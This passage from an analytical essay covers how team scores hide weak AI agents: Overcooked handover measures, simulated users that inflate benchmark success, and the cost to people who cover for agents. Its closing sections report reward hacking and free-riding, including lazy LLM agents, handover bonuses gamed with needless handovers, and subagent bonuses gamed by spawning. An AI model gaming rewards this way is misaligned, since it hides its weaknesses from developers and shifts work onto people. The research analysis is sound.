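Biswas and colleagues warn that people may hide an agent's deficiencies in this way. Besides the team score, they measured how often one partner's action enabled a useful action by the other, which they call constructive interdependence.

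### One onion across the counter

The count relies on STRIPS, a notation from automated planning that describes an action with three lists of facts. The preconditions must be true before the action can happen, and the action then makes the add effects true and the delete effects false.

Suppose a person in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the central counter. This makes the fact "onion on counter" true. The agent on the other side then picks the onion up, which it can do only if "onion on counter" is true. The two actions are interdependent because an effect of one is a precondition of the other:

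add(person puts onion down) ⊆ pre(agent picks onion up)

The person is the giver and the agent is the receiver. The handover is constructive only if it passes two more tests. First, the onion must end up in a soup that someone delivers. Second, the giver must not get the onion back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The handover is therefore not constructive if the agent puts the onion back on the counter and the person picks it up again, or if the onion is still in a half-filled pot when the round ends.

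Biswas and colleagues also counted handovers that one player started and the other never finished. Putting an onion on the counter counted as starting one.

### Four agents and four kinds of partner

The study tested four zero-shot coordination agents (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) in two kitchens. Cooperation is required in Forced Coordination and optional in Counter Circuit.

The first partner was a script in Counter Circuit that kept putting onions on the counter. The agent's part was to pick them up, fill the pot and serve. COLE ignored 89% of these handovers, MEP ignored 76%, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them. Runs with COLE averaged 0.6 constructive handovers, compared with about 4.4 if it had done its part. For MEP, the paper gives an average of 1.83 in the text and 0.83 in a table, but both are far below the 6.59 that was possible.

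COLE still averaged 36 points in these runs. At 20 points a soup, that is 1.8 soups, which take more than five onions, and fewer than one onion came across the counter. The script's role didn't include filling pots or serving, so COLE must have made the soups almost alone. Its low interdependence therefore doesn't mean that its partner was doing the work for it.

HSP and FCP delivered nothing when paired with the script. In the same kitchen, they averaged 160 and 100 points with a learned model of human play. The paper describes the length of a round inconsistently, so scores from different tests may not be comparable. But the learned model could fill pots and serve, while the script did neither, so the learned model may well have hidden a failure that the script exposed.

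When Biswas and colleagues paired each agent with a copy of itself, COLE and HSP both scored 120 in Counter Circuit. The two pairs reached that score in very different ways, with COLE's making 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP's making 1.8. Similarly, when paired with the human model, MEP scored more than COLE with far fewer handovers. However, MEP's handover figures for both kitchens are identical in the self-play and human-model tables, which may be a copying error.

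Finally, they recruited 36 people, five of whom took part in a pilot. The study had each person play 16 rounds with different agents:

| Agent | Optional: score | Optional: constructive handovers | Optional: person's handovers unanswered | Required: score | Required: constructive handovers | Required: person's handovers unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
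| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The score and the number of constructive handovers had a correlation of 0.81 in the kitchen where cooperation was required and 0.19 in the kitchen where it was optional. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures shared about 66% of their variation in the first kitchen and 4% in the second.

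The floor plan probably accounts for most of the strong correlation. In Forced Coordination, each soup takes four handovers, because three onions and a dish must come from the far side of the counter. COLE's score of 56.9 points equals 2.84 soups, which need about 11.4 handovers, almost exactly the number in the table. The other three agents are within 2% of the same ratio of handovers to soups. A high score in this kitchen therefore guarantees that the agent did its side of the work, because the person could not walk round the counter and do it. But an evaluator who already has the score learns little more from the number of handovers.

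In Counter Circuit, agents left 70% to 98% of people's handovers unanswered. Some of these were probably not meant as handovers, because the count would include someone who puts an onion down just to free their hands for a dish.

The players themselves noticed less of a problem. They gave the agents in Counter Circuit an average of 3.33 on a five-point scale for responding to their attempts to work together, significantly above neutral. Biswas and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't replace a record of what happened. The players may also have counted other behavior as a response, such as an agent getting out of their way.

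### What the count leaves out

Biswas and colleagues deliberately left out "pooled" work, in which each partner does a share alone and the results add up. Two cooks who each make whole soups have no constructive handovers, even if both are excellent. A person who does everything beside an idle agent has none either. In the invented kitchen, the first pair makes 4.2 soups a minute and the second makes 3, but an evaluator cannot tell them apart by their count of constructive handovers, which is zero for both.

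The interdependence count can also be high when a person has taken over one of the agent's subtasks. Suppose the agent delivers soup badly, so the person makes all the deliveries while the agent fills the pots. Every delivery then depends on a pot the agent filled, and if we count that as interdependence, each soup adds to the total even though the person is covering for the agent.

The user study is therefore good evidence that a team score doesn't measure cooperation when cooperation is optional. It is much weaker evidence about people compensating for a weak agent, which the paper warns about but doesn't measure.

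### Three rounds with the same person

An evaluator can learn more by having the same person play under three conditions. In the invented kitchen, where the person takes 10 seconds for either job, the results would be:

| Condition | Soups per minute |
|---|---|
| Person works alone | 3 |
| Person delivers, agent fills pots | 6 |
| Person fills pots, agent delivers | 1.5 |

When the person takes over the deliveries, the pair makes 6 soups a minute and the person alone makes 3, so the agent adds 3. Comparing the two scores would reveal an idle agent, because the pair would then make no more soups than the person alone, but it would not reveal that the agent is bad at deliveries, because the person does them all.

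The third condition does expose them. When the two partners swap jobs, output falls from 6 to 1.5, so most of the pair's success depends on the person having found the right division of work. The pair then makes only half as much as the person alone, so someone who left the deliveries to this agent without noticing the problem would produce more with it switched off.

A drop in the team's score after the person and the agent swap jobs isn't always the agent's fault, since the person might be slow at filling pots. The evaluator can check by timing each job separately or by replacing the agent with a second person.

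The same person should play all three rounds, because how much the agent adds depends on its partner. The slower person from the invented kitchen, who needs 25 seconds per delivery, makes 1.71 soups a minute alone and 2.4 after taking over every delivery. With this person, the same agent adds only 0.7 soups a minute instead of 3. An evaluator who tests it with one skilled player may overestimate what it will add for everyone else. People also improve with practice, so the order of the rounds should vary from person to person.

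The third condition is the hardest to arrange. Telling the person not to deliver may be enough, but putting a counter between them and the serving area is more reliable. Even then, the person can help indirectly, for example by clearing the agent's path. An agent with a fixed policy may also never try to deliver, so the pair delivers nothing. That result is still useful if the agent is supposed to be able to deliver.

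On many computer tasks, the agent can simply attempt the whole job alone, as the agents in the CowPilot study did.

### Subtasks and interventions

Success rates for each subtask can show a weakness that the team score hides, but they can mislead when a person has taken over a subtask. If the person collects every soup as soon as it is ready, the agent never attempts a delivery and so records no failures. The evaluator should therefore also count opportunities, such as the times a soup was ready while the agent had its hands free.

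A person could leave every tenth soup for the agent, so that it keeps getting chances while the kitchen keeps running. At 6 soups a minute, a ten-minute session would give the agent about six chances, which is enough to notice if it never delivers but too few to measure how often a fairly good agent fails.

Biswas and colleagues cite earlier measures of what each cook does, such as Productive Chef Actions and Chef Role Contribution, and point out that measures of participation do not capture how the partners depend on each other. But an evaluator looking for a takeover needs to know what each partner does, and especially how that changes over a session.

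A log that records only rescues can make an agent seem to have improved when a person has taken over its job. In the fictional round at the start, the player steps in when two soups are waiting and is soon delivering all of them. Such a log would show one or two rescues early on and none later. The log should also record who does each job from minute to minute, what the agent was doing when the person stepped in, and the person's reason if they can give one. Without these details, an evaluator might assume the person took over deliveries because the agent was bad at them, when the person just liked doing them.

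*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) offers a model for recording the reasons behind an outcome. It attributes failed customer-service conversations to the agent, the user or the environment. A language model helped sort the conversations, and researchers reviewed three batches of 100 while refining the categories. The last batch needed one correction. However, the study labeled only failures. Finding cases where people made up for an agent's weakness would require labeling successes too, because a task that the person rescued counts as a success.

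### Simulated users who make the task easy

Testing with people is expensive, so developers often use language models to simulate users. This removes the real person's help from the score, but a simulated user may help the agent in ways real people would not.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and a program checked whether it had left the company's database in the right state. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played that role, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

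The simulated customers were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer names, email addresses and order numbers that a real customer would give only when asked. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while many simulated customers calmly suggested another approach.

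Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that this creates an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success. That is a plausible explanation of the higher success rates, but they did not vary cooperativeness by itself. They also prompted one simulator to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more like those people's, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index, and the agent's success rates with the simulator matched its success rates with people less closely.

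Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. Four models designed to simulate users or to talk like people produced lower agent success rates than real people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suspect that these models had trouble following the task instructions, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that, on the same benchmark, success rates with a simulated user can be too low or too high compared with those with people. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running every task five times with a simulated user. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the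 simulated user, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

The way the tasks were sorted may explain part of the first gap. When a task fails in all five runs, bad luck is probably part of the reason, so it would succeed more often on average in another five runs, even with the same simulated user. This kind of luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, but the size of that drop is also uncertain because there were only three tasks at each level.

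Across the six levels, the average success rate was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with people in the United States. Simulation inflated the rate by a net 5 percentage points or so, compared with as much as 14 in the larger study. The two studies used different agents, tasks and participants, so their figures need not match. The choice of simulated user also affects the success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, success on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

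The agent alone was at fault in 49% of 45 failed conversations with simulated users, but in only 24% of 45 failed conversations with people. People caused 62% of their failures themselves, for instance by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. So a lower score with people doesn't measure only the agent's weakness either, particularly when the people are playing a role from written instructions.

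Making a simulated user sound more human may not solve the problem. Kantharuban and Mueller compared several simulators using 483 of the human conversations from the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. In one comparison, a simulator with no persona missed the real success rate by 9 percentage points, although a judge could nearly always tell it from a person. One with a generated persona was much harder to tell from a person but missed by 22 points.

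### Accepting broken work and repairing it

An easy user and a user who does the agent's subtask can both produce a good score, but the resulting work differs. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from replays of real sessions.

In the first, a simulated user wanted a complete package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both image files. Another delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The user called both results "perfect", lowering the standard to accept the second agent's incomplete work.

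In the second case, a user wanted a program that displays an aiming mark over a video game. The real user reported symptoms in plain language, such as the color not updating. The simulated user told the agent which function calls to correct and in which file, and later dictated several lines of code. If the agent follows such advice, the program may work, but the user has done part of the debugging.

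A good team score can also hide a weak agent when the simulated user can't edit files, as in *SWE-Together*, because the user can still diagnose the problem for the agent.

Customers who give every detail at the start are somewhere in between. The agent still has to carry out the request, but it no longer has to work out what to ask. If asking good questions is part of the agent's job, the user has done some of that job too. An evaluator needs a different check for each kind of help:

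| Simulated user | Finished work | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Approves broken work | Incomplete or faulty | Inspect the work and disregard the approval |
| Gives every detail at the start | May be good | Compare how early real users give the same details |
| Diagnoses faults and dictates fixes | May be good | Trace who supplied each diagnosis and fix |

The benchmark used in the customer-service studies already applies the first check, because its program inspects the database rather than measuring customer satisfaction. Approval of broken work therefore can't directly raise the score, though the other two kinds of help can.

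For the third check, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues have a language model list the important pieces of information in a session, such as requirements, decisions and diagnoses, and attribute each to the user or the agent. They then compare the share that simulated users supply with the share that real users supply. Suppose real users supply 40% of the information and simulated users 60%. The odds that a piece came from the user are 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the real sessions and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the simulated ones. The second is 2.25 times the first, so the simulator scores 100 / 2.25 = 44 out of 100. A simulator that supplied too little information by the same factor would get the same score, so the evaluator also has to check whether it supplied too much or too little.

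Their main experiment tested whether existing methods for judging simulated users can detect such faults. They planted ten faults, one at a time, in otherwise normal simulated users. Some users approved broken work, some acted as fellow debuggers, and others pursued the wrong goal or favored a particular agent. Three sets of measures adapted from earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten faults. Users who approved broken work even got higher combined scores than normal users. An evaluator who relied on these scores could choose a simulator that hides more of an agent's failures.

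The new measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose detected all ten faults, but a fault counted as detected if even one measure fell reliably. In mixed groups, where up to half of the simulated sessions contained a user who approved broken work, none of the new measures of group behavior could distinguish the group from a normal one.

### Fixes that nobody reports

In ordinary use, an agent's developer may learn even less about a weakness than an evaluator does, because people who can work around it have no particular reason to report it. Hospitals have the same problem with missing supplies and information. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) defines a workaround as something that gets around or temporarily fixes a perceived obstacle to the work.

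Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 166 problems in which something was missing, broken or in the way. In 93% of these, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient, without telling anyone or looking into the cause.

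One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, plus a few extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients had clean beds, but nobody responsible for the linen learned that it had run out, and the other unit now had less. Tucker and Edmondson argue that fixes like this prevent improvement by hiding the problem from those who could correct it. Each fix also takes time away from finding the cause, and the nurse may be just as busy the next time the linen runs out.

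The nurses were short of time rather than careless, and many enjoyed solving problems without help. Of the 12 Tucker and Edmondson interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions themselves. Only 7% of responses to problems drew attention to the underlying cause, even though a single call to the right person counted as doing so. *When Problem-Solving Undermines Safety* (Carrasco Filippo, 2024) calls the two responses "fixing and forgetting" and "fixing and reporting", and applies the distinction to aviation.

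A player who delivers the agent's soups solves the immediate problem but leaves its cause in place. The developer sees a good team score, has no reason to improve the agent's deliveries, and releases the next version with the same weakness. If players also get better at covering for the agent, the score may rise from month to month while the agent stays the same.

This argument is an analogy, since Tucker and Edmondson did not study AI agents. How well it applies probably depends on what record people leave of the problems they run into. The programmers in the SWE-chat logs mostly told the agent what was wrong, so a developer could read their complaints. Someone who corrects a line by hand without comment leaves only a changed file. A nurse can at least call the linen service to report a problem, but a player in Overcooked has no way to report one.

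### When the team score is the right measure

If the same person will always be there to deliver the soup, though, a restaurant owner has no reason to care how well the agent would deliver it. The team's 6 soups a minute is then the right figure to compare with the alternatives, and paying more for an agent that delivers well would gain nothing. A test that forces the agent to deliver could even mislead the owner into rejecting an agent that works well with the staff.

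The reply is correct for that owner, but "the same person" has to include the same skill, the same knowledge of the agent and the same number of agents to look after. Suppose the owner adds a second agent. The person still makes 6 deliveries a minute. The two agents have 120 seconds of working time between them in each minute, which they spend filling all *x* pots and delivering the *x* − 6 soups that the person can't get to:

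10*x* + 40(*x* − 6) = 120

This gives *x* = 7.2 soups a minute. If the agents could deliver in 10 seconds, the three cooks would make 9. The score with one agent was 6 in both cases, so the owner could not have predicted the difference from that score.

People also go on holiday or leave the job, and a new employee may need several rounds to learn what the last one knew. A developer who publishes a benchmark score is in a weaker position than the owner, because the developer usually doesn't know who will work with the agent or whether anyone will.

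## What covering for the agent costs the person

The restaurant owner may be right to look only at the 6 soups a minute, but the person delivering them has other concerns. In the invented kitchen, that person was no busier after the takeover, but being busy is only part of the price. Covering for an agent can cost a person at least four things:

- They may have to do more, such as walk to the serving area for every soup.
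- They have to watch the agent and predict what it will do. A player who delivers only the soups the agent leaves behind has to keep looking at the pots.
- They break off their own work. A player who is carrying an onion when a soup finishes has to put it down, deliver the soup and come back for it.
- They become responsible for the result. Once a player delivers every soup, one that stands too long looks like their mistake.

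These costs can move in opposite directions. Someone who takes over every delivery acts more but watches less, because they no longer have to guess whether the agent will do it. The reverse is true for someone who waits by the pot in case the agent fails.

### What researchers can measure

Actions are the easiest to count because the game log already contains them. The figure for extra control presses in the spacecraft study came from such a count. But the count leaves out time spent waiting, such as when a player stands still for ten seconds to see whether the agent will pick up a dish. It also doesn't separate wasted trips from useful ones.

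Timing how long each partner is busy or idle has a similar problem, since a person who stands and watches appears to be resting. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) treats timing as one way to measure fluency, or how smoothly the partners' activities fit together. One such measure is the share of the task during which both partners are active. A person who keeps dropping one job to rescue another could also score well on this measure. To find interruptions, a researcher has to record what the person was doing before each rescue and how long they took to get back to it.

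Researchers can also ask people how hard they worked, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls it the de facto method. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, drew on ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. The questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did. The overall score is a weighted average of the six.

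Unlike a game log, this questionnaire can detect the strain of watching the agent. However, its ratings cover the whole task, and a frantic kitchen is tiring even with a perfect partner. To find out how much of the strain comes from the agent, a researcher has to change the agent and keep the kitchen the same. The overall score can also hide opposing effects, for example if a takeover makes the work more tiring but less frustrating.

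Responsibility is harder to measure. Hoffman's fluency questionnaire comes close with an item on whether the person had to carry the team, but someone might agree with it out of pride or as a complaint.

Both questionnaires score low in the HRI Scale Database, where expert reviewers rate how carefully researchers developed and documented their scales. The fluency scale gets 46 out of 100 and NASA-TLX gets 38. A scale with a low rating may still measure what it is meant to, but the popularity of NASA-TLX is weak evidence that it does.

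### How long people spend checking

Repair is easier to time than checking. In Guo and colleagues' study of web agents, people were in control for an average of 24 of the 117 seconds a set task took. During the other 93 seconds, a person might have followed every click or read their email, and the record of who was in control doesn't show which. The task therefore took between 24 and 117 seconds of the person's attention.

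The extra time is clearer for Dell'Acqua's recruiters, because judging applications was their only task. They spent ten more seconds per application with the weaker AI, or a little more than five minutes over 32 applications. Reading the recommendations can't explain this, because the better AI also gave recommendations and didn't slow recruiters down. In return for the extra time, recruiters made about one more correct decision in 32. An employer might accept five more minutes of work to avoid one bad interview, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications might not.

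### Three agents and four jobs at once

Results from Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) complicate the natural assumption that a weaker agent makes the person work harder. Their paper, *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, mainly presents a way to choose an agent's inputs and rewards from recorded data, without trying every version on people. They then tested the resulting agent with 19 people.

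Each person did four jobs at once in a NASA simulation. They kept a crosshair on a moving target, reset gauges and warning lights, worked pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and responded to spoken commands. An agent could take over one job at a time and would do it almost perfectly. The agents' weak subtask, if they had one, was choosing which job to take and when.

There were three agents:

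- The rule-based agent stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded, and took the job farthest from the one they were working on.
- The trained agent had learned when to step in from recordings of an earlier study, which included measurements such as heart rate.
- The fine-tuned agent started out the same as the trained one but kept learning during the session.

Everyone had one session of 52.5 minutes with the rule-based agent and another with one of the other two, chosen at random. The decimals in the published averages imply that nine people got the trained agent and ten the fine-tuned one. Within each session, the load switched between light, normal and heavy every 7.5 minutes. People rated the agent after each of these periods and filled in longer questionnaires at the end:

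| Average rating | Rule-based | Trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, after the session (NASA-TLX) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Effort, during the session (1–5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Trust, during the session (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "I can rely on the AI", after the session (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.0 |
| "I trust the AI", after the session (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.4 |

Singh and colleagues conclude from the final questionnaires that people trusted the fine-tuned agent most but also had the highest workload with it. They suggest that people had to monitor and interpret its more complex behavior. They attribute the low workload with the trained agent to its limited interventions, which required little effort from people but also gave them less support.

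The workload ranking is the same in both sets of ratings, but the evidence for the rest of this account is weaker. People trusted the trained agent most during the sessions, but afterwards the three agents scored within a tenth of a point of each other on the statement "I trust the AI". It is also unclear whether the trained agent was the least active, because it took over the gauges least often but the spoken commands most often.

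The groups were also small, and different people gave the NASA-TLX scores for the trained and fine-tuned agents. A standard test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the gap between the scores could be due to chance.

It is also hard to say which agent was the weakest. People missed the fewest gauge and light failures with the trained agent, kept the fuel in range best with the rule-based one, and handled the spoken commands best with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned agent came last on both gauges and fuel, so its poor choices may have caused some of the extra work. Still, people reported the most work with it even though they rated it the highest of the three for being able to take over complicated tasks, at 4.5 out of 5.

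An agent that is better at a subtask can take up more of the person's time if its successes are unpredictable. Suppose one agent in the invented kitchen never delivers soup, so the person spends 10 seconds delivering each one. Another agent delivers four soups in ten, but nobody can predict which four. The person spends 5 seconds on each soup watching what the agent does, and then delivers the other six. This takes an average of 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11 seconds per soup, one second more than with the agent that never delivers.

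In general, if watching takes *w* seconds, delivering takes *d* seconds, and the agent delivers a share *p* of the soups, the person saves time only if

*w* + (1 − *p*)*d* < *d*, which means *p* > *w*/*d*.

Here the agent has to deliver more than half the soups before it saves the person any time. If it always delivered from the top pot and never from the bottom one, the person could stop watching, and even a few deliveries would save time. How much work a weakness causes therefore depends on how predictable it is as well as how severe.

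### Work that comes from the floor plan

The division of work can also change while the agent stays the same. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* by generating new Overcooked kitchens. They trained a program on kitchens based on 77 levels of the commercial games to produce layouts in a similar style. Many of these layouts were unusable, for example because nobody could reach the pot, so a second program repaired them with as few changes as possible. They then searched for kitchens in which a simulated person and a robot would split the work in different ways.

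In some of the resulting kitchens, the onions, dishes, pot and serving counter all lay along a narrow corridor. The best plan for the pair was for the cook inside it to do everything. In others, each cook had a pot nearby, and they shared the work about equally.

Twenty-seven people then played in 12 of the kitchens with a robot that used the same planning method throughout. In simulation, the pair had split the work evenly in three of these kitchens and unevenly in another three. The other six differed in how smoothly the pair had worked. Fontaine and colleagues compared how many onions, plates and finished orders the person and the robot each handled. The gaps in onions and orders were significantly larger in the uneven kitchens than in the even ones, but the gap in plates was not.

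The analysis used the size of each gap but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the person or the robot did more. It also measured workload by the number of objects, not by people's reports of how hard they had worked. But it shows that a researcher who tests one agent in a corridor and another in an open room can't attribute the whole difference in workload to the agents.

People in the study also quickly gave way to the robot. In simulation, the two cooks got stuck for much longer in some kitchens than in others, but with real people the time spent stuck did not differ significantly because they let the robot pass. One participant complained that it sometimes blocked the way, though another appreciated that it stood aside in a narrow passage. Because people made way for it, the time spent stuck could give the false impression that the robot moved equally well in every kitchen.

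### What happens to the helper's own work

A person who covers for an agent may have to leave other work undone. Barnes and colleagues measured this in 68 human teams of four students, who defended an airspace in a 30-minute computer simulation. Each member guarded one quarter of the map but could also clear enemy craft from a teammate's quarter.

In some teams, 36 enemy craft entered each member's quarter. In the others, 72 entered one member's quarter and 24 entered each of the other three, so the total was the same. The researchers counted how many craft the other three members cleared from that member's quarter and how many they failed to clear from their own.

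When members had equal workloads, teams that gave more help neglected more of their own work. When one member was overloaded, this relationship was much weaker and not statistically significant, presumably because the helpers had time to spare.

Across all the teams, however, more help went with less neglect, probably because overloaded members received most of the help and their helpers had the lightest loads. The paper nevertheless counts this correlation as support for the idea that helping leads to neglect. The case for that idea rests on the teams with equal loads. Those teams chose how much to help, so the link between helping and neglect might reflect disorganization, with members wandering into each other's quarters and neglecting their own.

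The teams then had ten minutes to plan before a second round of 30 minutes. Members who had received a lot of help in the first round cleared fewer craft in the second than their earlier performance and new load would predict. This happened only when a teammate could see their load without going to look. Barnes and colleagues propose that the help made people dependent or let them slack off, but they measured neither. A simpler possibility is that teammates kept clearing craft from the helped member's quarter, which left fewer for that member to clear. They could have agreed to do this during the ten minutes of planning.

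Covering for an AI agent uses up a person's limited time, just as covering for a human teammate does. An agent with a fixed policy can't lose motivation as a human teammate might, but it may still do less because the person leaves it less to do. For example, if the agent delivers only when it finds a finished soup and the person always gets to the soup first, the agent will have nothing to deliver. An agent that keeps learning might also miss the practice it needs to improve, though we can't tell from the airspace experiment whether this happens.

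Human teammates can also ask for help, and they may feel obliged to return it when the load shifts. But unless an agent's designers have programmed it to ask for help or to take over when its human partner falls behind, that person has to notice every problem and may get no help in return.

Monitoring an agent could be demanding, because if it never asks for help, the person may have to keep checking on it for the whole session. In a summary of their research for Social Science Space (2011), Porter, Gogus and Yu argue that monitoring a teammate is less demanding than backing them up. That is plausible when a glance at a colleague is enough.

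The same summary reports that backing up helped teams most in the early rounds, while members were still learning the task, and when someone had more work than they could handle. A human beginner usually needs less help as they learn. An agent with a fixed policy will need as much help in the twentieth round as in the first, so the person bears the same burden every time.

### A burden or a role

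Some people prefer to do the job they took over from the agent. The players in the study by McDonald and Gonzalez apparently liked delivering soup, so taking that job away to lighten their workload would not have benefited them.

*Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* (Tausch, Kluge and Adolph, 2020) describes a factory worker who builds electrical switchgear next to a robot. Some jobs only the robot can do, such as lifting heavy parts, and some only the worker can do, such as fixing small signs to loose cables. Either of them can do the rest. If the robot's work isn't good enough, the worker takes over that job and gives the robot another. The worker can also give the robot a job when their hands get tired.

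Tausch and colleagues expect this kind of control to make work more satisfying and to help people keep their skills. They contrast it with the older practice of automating everything possible and leaving people the rest. Their model is theoretical and the worker is an invented example, but the model suggests one reason the same takeover can feel different to different people. The factory worker can give jobs away as well as take them, while a player whose agent never delivers can only take over the deliveries or let the soups pile up.

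Workload ratings can help distinguish a burden from a valued role, but only partly. In the NASA simulation, people rated their effort at 74.5 with the fine-tuned agent and 65.5 with the rule-based one, but their frustration was nearly equal, at 48.0 and 48.9. They may have worked harder without resenting it. They also agreed strongly that the human was the most important member of the team, with averages between 6.15 and 6.3 out of 7 for all three agents. Their agreement could be pride, a complaint, or just an accurate description, because the agent could take only one of the four jobs at a time.

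Researchers could find out more by offering to take the job back. After a player has delivered soups for several rounds, the experimenter could swap in an agent that delivers well, let the player watch it, and ask who should deliver from then on. Players who give up the job at once were probably doing it only because they had to. Those who keep it may enjoy delivering, but they may also have got used to it or still not trust the agent, so the experimenter should ask them why.

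## How agents and their designers can respond

Most of the agents that people covered for in these studies had already stopped learning. An agent that keeps learning could get better at its weak subtask, so the person could stop covering for it. But if it learns from the team score, the person's help can remove its incentive to improve.

### Why a learning agent may leave the hard part alone

Suppose the agent in the invented kitchen earns 20 points for each soup the pair delivers, and with enough practice could deliver a soup in 10 seconds instead of 40:

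| Points per minute | Agent delivers in 40 seconds | Agent delivers in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes every delivery | 30 | 120 |
| Person makes every delivery | 120 | 120 |

If the agent learns to deliver faster, the score rises by 90 points a minute when the agent has to make the deliveries, but not at all when the person makes them. Practicing also lowers the score in the meantime, because one slow delivery takes the agent 40 seconds and leaves it time to fill only two pots in that minute. If the person keeps delivering as before, the pair makes about two soups instead of six. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward, so this agent would learn to avoid deliveries.

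Researchers who train several agents together call this the "lazy agent" problem. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two soccer players who are both rewarded for the team's goals. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots than when the stronger one does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. The paper's method learns to predict the team's reward as a sum of parts, one for each agent, so that each agent can learn from its own part.

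That helps an agent that can't tell whether its own action or its partner's earned the reward. It wouldn't help much in the invented kitchen, where the agent adds nothing by delivering faster. "Difference rewards", which score an agent on how much more the team achieves with it than without it, have the same limitation. The person makes 3 soups a minute alone and the pair makes 6, so the agent would earn 60 points a minute however fast it could deliver.

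The problem has since appeared in teams of language models. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists free-riding under a shared reward among five recurring failures. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of agents in which one plans the solution to a math problem and the other carries it out. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. The pair's score on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

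The training method contributed to the laziness, as did having a helpful partner. It divided the learning signal by the number of turns, so with equal rewards, a turn in a two-turn solution got about twice the weight of a turn in a four-turn solution. This favored short exchanges, in which one agent contributed little. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it, so Zhang and colleagues also gave each step credit for how much it changed the next one. But a step can change the next one without helping, just as a cook who blocks the corridor changes what the other cook does. This is presumably why they also kept a reward for correct answers.

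### Paying for handovers

Biswas and colleagues tried rewarding cooperation directly. They retrained three of their four Overcooked agents (FCP, MEP and HSP) with a bonus for constructive interdependence, their count of handovers that end in a delivered soup:

reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence

Over 5 million timesteps of training, constructive handovers rose steadily among agents trained with the bonus and hardly changed among those trained without it. The task reward was about the same either way. The paper calls these experiments preliminary and reports no games between the retrained agents and people. The agents might have learned handovers that suit their training partners but that a person would ignore or find annoying.

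An agent could also earn the bonus with needless handovers. The definition excludes passing one onion back and forth, but a cook standing next to the pot could still lay each onion on the counter for the partner to put in. Suppose this adds four handovers per soup, each counting as 1, and a soup is worth 20 points. The agent then earns 20 + 0.3 × 4 = 21.2 points per soup, so it earns more in total even if the pair makes up to about 5.7% fewer soups. If a soup were worth 1 point, as in some versions of the game, the bonus would be larger than the reward for the soup.

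The flat task reward is therefore only partly reassuring. It shows that the extra handovers did little harm, but the pairs should have made more soup if those handovers had saved much walking.

The language model Kimi K2.5 had a similar problem when it was trained to split work among subagents, because it tended to do everything as a single agent. Its developers added a bonus for starting subagents. The model could earn that bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so the developers also rewarded subtasks that the subagents finished. Both bonuses faded to zero during training. A bonus for handovers could fade in the same way. Handovers that save walking would still earn reward through the extra soups they make possible, while needless ones would no longer earn any.

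Even a perfectly tuned bonus may not make the agent better at its weak subtask, because the agent could earn the bonus by filling pots while the person makes every delivery.

### Training with partners who adapt

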